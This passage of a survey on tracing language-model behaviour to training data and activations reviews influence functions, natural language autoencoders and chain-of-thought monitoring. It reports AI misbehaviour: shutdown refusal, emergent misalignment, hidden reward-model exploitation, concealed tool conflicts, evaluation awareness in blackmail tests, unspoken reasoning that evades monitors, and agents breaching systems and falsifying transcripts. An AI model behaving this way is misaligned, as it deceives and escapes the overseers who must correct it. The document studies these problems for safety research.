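K and Søgaard give a related example in which two neighbouring points hold a decision boundary in place. Removing either one hardly moves the boundary, but removing both moves it a long way. Testing the points one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Knocking out GPT-2 small's name movers had the same effect, because other heads took over. The problem is likely to be worse for language models because web text is full of near-copies. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate.

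A training example's influence on the model's loss on that same example can be more stable across training runs. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) measured this using scores computed from the first layer of two language networks. Between runs that differed in initialisation, data order and batch size, the scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.94. They are useful for finding mislabelled or unusual examples, but they don't explain a model's response to a new input.

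### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They traced most of the mismatch to three differences. First, retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate starts from the trained network. Second, the formula usually includes a damping term that keeps the parameters close to their current values. Third, further training improves a network that has not converged, even if no example is removed. In most of their networks, the errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹ were at least ten times smaller.

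Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target for the estimate, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ is the network's current parameters, Dᵢ measures how far its prediction on example i has moved from the current one, and λ is the amount of damping. The function describes how the finished network would change if it were adjusted to do slightly better or worse on z while otherwise staying much the same. Influence functions closely match this response on a wide range of tasks.

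That reply justifies the calculation, but not its use to explain how training produced a behaviour. Someone who asks why a model talks about being shut down usually wants to know what it would have said if it had never been trained on certain novels, whereas the reply concerns a small adjustment to a model already trained on them.

Retraining does not always give a single answer either. *f-INE* (2025) describes a case in which removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one training run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The average effect is the same, so which example matters more depends on whether a developer trains once or trains many times and keeps the best model.

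### Influential documents for models of up to 52 billion parameters

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, approximated it with a method called EK-FAC. The method builds each layer's part of the Hessian separately from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two tables have a million each. They applied the method only to the MLP layers of four models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text.

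One response in the study came from an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal learns that the crew is leaving it behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Influential passages also became more abstract with model size in programming and mathematics, and larger models drew more on text in other languages.

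No single passage had much influence on any of the eight responses for which Grosse and colleagues plotted influences. An influence of 1 would mean that adding a copy of the passage to the training data multiplied the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. No passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. It would therefore be wrong to explain any of these responses by naming one document.

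The influences also depended on word order. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero. This fits the reversal curse, since training on "A is B" would then hardly change the probability of A after B.

Retraining models to check these results would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with Bae's alternative target instead. They did this for only the smallest of the language models, but the finding about abstraction depends most on the larger ones, for which nobody tested the method. They also expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of circuits or the delayed success of the network that learned to add. The shutdown response came from a larger model with post-training, while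 they calculated influences only for pretrained models. Their results concern how such a response became available to the assistant and do not explain why the assistant gave it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to the approximation of the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

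### Matching text and finding procedures

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long stretches of a response that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training data, and displays the documents that contain them within seconds. A match proves that the model could have copied the phrase, but the model might have written the same words without that document.

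Word searches also miss documents that influenced the model without using the same words as its answer. In earlier tests of tracing facts, word searches often beat influence methods because the relevant documents shared words with the answer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark, removed this overlap by consistently corrupting labels in the training data, and influence methods then did better. Retraining confirmed that they had found the examples whose removal changed the model's factual answers most.

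The documents that most influence a model's reasoning may not contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to estimate how pretraining documents influenced two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer, and the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of the same type. Those documents often demonstrated a method, for example in code or a worked formula. This suggests that the models had learned procedures and not just memorised results, but Ruis and colleagues did not test this by pretraining the models again without those documents.

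### Following every step of training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how a small change in each training example's weight would have altered the final output, without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same training set always produces the same model, and then works backwards through every training step.

A two-step example with one parameter illustrates the method. Let θ start at 0, and let each training step move it halfway towards the current example. If the examples are 4 and then 6, θ moves to 2 and then to 4. The second example contributes 2. The first also moves θ by 2, but the next step halves that effect, so it contributes 1. Training without the first example ends at 3, and without the second at 2, which matches subtracting each contribution from 4. In the opposite order, θ ends at 3.5, and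 the 4 contributes 0.5. An example's influence therefore depends on when it appears, and the method accounts for this.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by retraining the model many times, each time without a random 1% of the training data, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Removing more data made the predictions less accurate.

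The method works about equally well for labelled photographs and for text, but explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to explain many outputs by measuring combinations of them. They tested this on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters.

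Gemma-2B had learned most of what it knew before the part of training that Ilyas and Engstrom traced. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried to trace training from the beginning. They trained models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic written in four ways: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", instructions in words, and traces of computer code. They then tested the models on problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training problems.

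Tracing the whole training run failed in a model with 86 million parameters. The backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, and over 30,518 steps the numbers became so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth produced usable scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Tracing 100 steps at a time worked much better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in a model with 152 million parameters.

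| Work | Model | Part of training traced | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Digit classifier, 2,616 parameters | All, by approximation | 0.86 |
| Basu and colleagues | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 25.5 million | All, by approximation | Below 0.15 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 | All | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, 2 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million | All | 0.17 to 0.22 |
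| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million | 100 steps at a time | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Grosse and colleagues | Language models, 810 million to 52 billion | Pretraining, by approximation | Not tested |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some tests removed single examples and others removed groups. But tracing worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning than for an 86-million-parameter model's whole training, which suggests that the length of the training run is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters.

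### Documents and kinds of document

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the learning algorithm, the ranking of individual passages changed almost completely, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. But the same kinds of passage, worked examples and single facts, were always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful.

The networks that learned modular addition used different frequencies when trained from different seeds, but the same general method. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that the contributions of broad kinds of text changed in similar ways across runs with different initial parameters or data orders, except in one run of a 410-million-parameter model.

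For a complete pretraining run, it therefore still looks reasonable to claim, as Tan and Liu do, that the exact contribution of one example is probably impossible to calculate. This limit matters less if explanations should be about kinds of text rather than single examples. An explanation that holds for only one random seed is true of that model, but it would not help a developer decide what to change in the next training run.

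### Removing data and training again

Researchers can directly test a claim about a kind of training data by changing the data and training again. Lee and colleagues retrained their 152-million-parameter model from the point where it was beginning to learn the arithmetic task. It solved none of the 200 test problems when they deleted the worked examples, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of passages at random. It solved 126 when they deleted the single facts, and deleting the code traces or the verbal instructions made little difference. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

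In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on those questions. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

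In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant still supplied insecure code, but the misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. A likely explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming the people it was helping, and the model learned to behave like such an assistant in general.

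*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found evidence for this inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after similar fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had responded mainly to the words of morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

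Together, the two studies link a change in the training data to a change in a feature, and that feature to the model's answers. Neither study required estimating the influence of any single training example. Few other explanations of a large model cover both its training and its internal workings.

### How far this reaches into pretraining

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples takes far less compute than pretraining it, but the explanation depends on a feature for dubious characters that the model had already learned in pretraining, before it was trained on insecure code. Researchers would have to remove each kind of text and pretrain the model again to find out whether the feature came from novels, film scripts or online arguments.

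Earlier training can considerably change the effect of later data. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26. The arithmetic data alone cannot explain this difference.

Researchers can experiment on pretraining in smaller models, such as the OLMo models that Huang and colleagues trained, but measuring the effects of individual examples takes much more compute. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small by averaging over 50 random seeds, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Extrapolating from small models is also risky if Grosse and colleagues are right that the influential documents change with model size.

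A supervised model's behaviour can be easier to trace to its training data when the cause is a wrong label. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then checked the emails in order of how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same email. This found the wrong labels faster than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst. A wrong label is a specific error that a person can recognise and correct, and most web text has nothing equivalent.

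Otherwise, labels have helped little. A label gives the right answer for an example but doesn't show how much that example affected the model or what else the model learned from it. The fine-tuning data in the insecure-code experiment were labelled in the same sense as ImageNet, because each request came with the exact response the model was supposed to give. The researchers could read every response, and the result still surprised them. Older image classifiers were easier to study mainly because their datasets were small enough to search completely and their training runs were cheap enough to repeat.

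## Explanations of language models in words

Asking a language model to describe its own processing, or another model's, is quicker than retraining a model or tracing its circuits. An image classifier can't give such a description because it only returns probabilities for its classes. A language model's description may be wrong, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but researchers found no sign of carrying inside the model.

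### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a model's activation at one token into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model being explained. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the verbaliser's text and has to output the original activation.

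Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this arrangement. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot check a description against the truth. They treat it as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. With h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation, the score is

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

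Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the two averages are 0.12 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training had two stages. The researchers first cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They trained both copies on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of those descriptions.

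The second stage needs no labels because the activation itself is the target, much as the next word is in pretraining. Earlier methods, which trained models to answer questions about activations, could use only questions whose answers researchers already knew. But the reconstruction objective doesn't make the text readable, and some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as their scores rose. So the descriptions are readable because they began as one language model's guesses about another. The researchers did not carefully study what biases this introduces.

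The two copies might also have developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. To check, the group paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus autoencoder improved only from 83% to 86%.

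The Opus autoencoder rebuilt activations less accurately than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. Opus 4.6 is presumably the largest of the three models, so this is weak evidence that larger models are not harder to describe in this way. The researchers warn against treating the results as a comparison of model sizes, because the autoencoders had different amounts of training and the models differ in ways other than size.

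They also point out that a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that descriptions recover real information from an activation, but not that the descriptions reveal anything a person couldn't learn by reading the conversation.

### Fluent and false

Many descriptions contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than those about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and distrust single details.

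The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstruction score rose, so a high score does not guarantee that a description is true. Deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

These checks also cover only statements about the input, which can be compared with the original text, and not statements such as "the model suspects a trick". A linear probe is too simple to draw its own conclusions, but the verbaliser is a capable language model and could draw some that the original model did not. If an activation encoded "Dallas" and "capital of the state", the verbaliser could work out "Austin" and report it as something the original model had inferred.

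As with a probe, a true description may not explain anything, because the rest of the network may not use the information it describes. The description is causal only if changing what it describes would change the output.

### Editing a description to change the output

An autoencoder makes this easy to test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line about a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and called the difference between them Δ. They then changed the model's own activation h to

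h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

The intervention was fairly crude, since at that strength the change is half as long as the activation. It worked only about half the time, and some of the lines barely made sense. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in 3.5 Haiku, but there they used the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. A description from another layer may accurately describe an activation that matters less to the answer.

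The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and applied the resulting change in activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change in activation had less effect.

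This is better evidence, because nothing in the edit named an odd number. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the group could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Neither experiment shows that the original description was true, because adding a direction that means "mouse and not rabbit" could produce a mouse whether or not the model had been planning a rabbit. The experiments do show that the reconstructor's directions have roughly the same meaning in the model as the text, and that the output depends on them. As a test, researchers could make similar edits to statements they know to be false. If those edits changed the output just as reliably, a successful edit would not be evidence that the original description was true.

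### Checks by other methods

A description can also suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. In one case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this hypothesis. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active when the model read the question, and they outweighed the features for 92 that came from the tool.

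Some of the descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph confirms where the number came from, but it does not confirm this reading of "deception".

In another case, descriptions led the researchers to examples in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Before one Russian reply, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found some. Retraining without those examples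 would directly test whether they caused the behavior, but the researchers used the descriptions to work out what to search for without estimating any example's influence on the model.

### Unspoken signs that a conversation is a test

Developers test how models behave in risky situations, but the results mean little if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the description of one of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

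Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this *unverbalised evaluation awareness*. To measure it, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were "aware" on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

Counting a response on the strength of a single description makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the chance for 50 independent descriptions would be

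1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Rates barely above 5% are weak evidence on their own, so the comparison with ordinary use is important. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers could not directly check whether the model "believed" it was in a test, so they made changes that should affect such a belief. They found directions in activation space by comparing a prompt that said the model was in a test with a similar prompt that did not. Pushing activations one way along these directions raised the measure on all six evaluations, and pushing the other way lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

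The steering experiment is the most convincing of these checks, since the researchers found the directions without the autoencoder. It shows that changing what the model represents changes the descriptions, but it does not show how often the model represents a conversation as a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measured awareness was even lower than the awareness expressed in the model's own writing, perhaps because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands.

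### Finding a hidden objective

A harder trial used a version of 3.5 Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit faults in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 such faults, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this.

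AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known faults in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks but none for the idea connecting the quirks.

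The Oxford documents were not in the autoencoder's training data, but it had started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already reflected them. The choice of layer also mattered, because an autoencoder for a later layer revealed individual quirks but not their common cause. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage.

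This method might not work at all for some behaviour. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it. Each activation also needs about 500 tokens of description, so describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading this text takes much less work than reading activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring it for signs of an intention to misbehave, but describe the method as imperfect and possibly fragile.

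Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the one in the hint, the hint made the difference, so an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. In 2025 figures cited by Longterm Wiki, reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 25% to 39% of such cases.

This is a good test because adding the hint is an intervention, and the researchers know what it changed. The test reveals omissions but doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false. Written steps can also fail to determine the answer. For example, GPT-4 got a letter wrong while decoding a word but still gave the right word. Editing a written step and letting the model continue would show whether the answer depends on that step.

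Written reasoning explains even less if the model doesn't need it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that this is becoming more common. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

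Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers report the same trend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

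The mathematics results show what models can do without visible working, but not how much of their reasoning they leave out when they are free to write. Written reasoning can still be very useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its usual monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that this monitoring was not running.

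Henry also describes how outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research tried to explain the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another, but could not run the main model involved. They therefore relied mostly on the agents' own words, and could not test an explanation by changing an activation and running the model again. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

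### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team would work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by experiment, choosing for each problem a measurable task that could stand in for the real goal. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

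In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two examples that influenced him. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations, but it was also very good at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference from the model's activations seemed to stop it from treating the evaluations as tests, so they could be used again. Nanda stresses that this didn't require a nearly complete understanding of the model.

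His other example is his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For months, the team tried to improve measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model, and he thinks he learned little from it. Practical tasks were more revealing. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

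Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, rather than mainly on fully explaining how networks work. Part of this work is improving and deploying monitors that read a model's activations directly, in case a problem doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

Some of the laboratories' reasons concern feasibility. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. His judgement deserves weight, since he spent years on the ambitious programme and had reasons to want it to succeed. But it concerns a very high standard. Guaranteeing that a model never deceives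 anyone would require researchers to rule out every mechanism that could produce deception, whereas explaining why it answered "Austin" requires them to find only what that answer depended on.

The retreat does not show that language models are harder to explain than networks trained on labelled data, because nobody has a complete account of InceptionV1 either. Experts also still disagree about how far the ambitious approach can go, as Cammarata's renewed case for studying neurons shows.

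Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have already attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find out quickly why this happened. These would be good reasons to prefer quick, partial explanations even if a complete account were certain to arrive in ten years, so they are not evidence that a complete account is impossible.

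*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew objections from people who think the field will understand less because of the change. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical value of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge every method by its immediate usefulness, only useful methods survive, whether or not they produce understanding. It adds that natural language autoencoders fail on both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace a description to the part of an activation that led to it, and the description may be made up.

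Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both faults. But their method is not useless, since it helped agents uncover a hidden objective and helped researchers find faulty training data. The objection about understanding is harder to answer, because an autoencoder can show that a model has planned a rhyme but not how the model found it.
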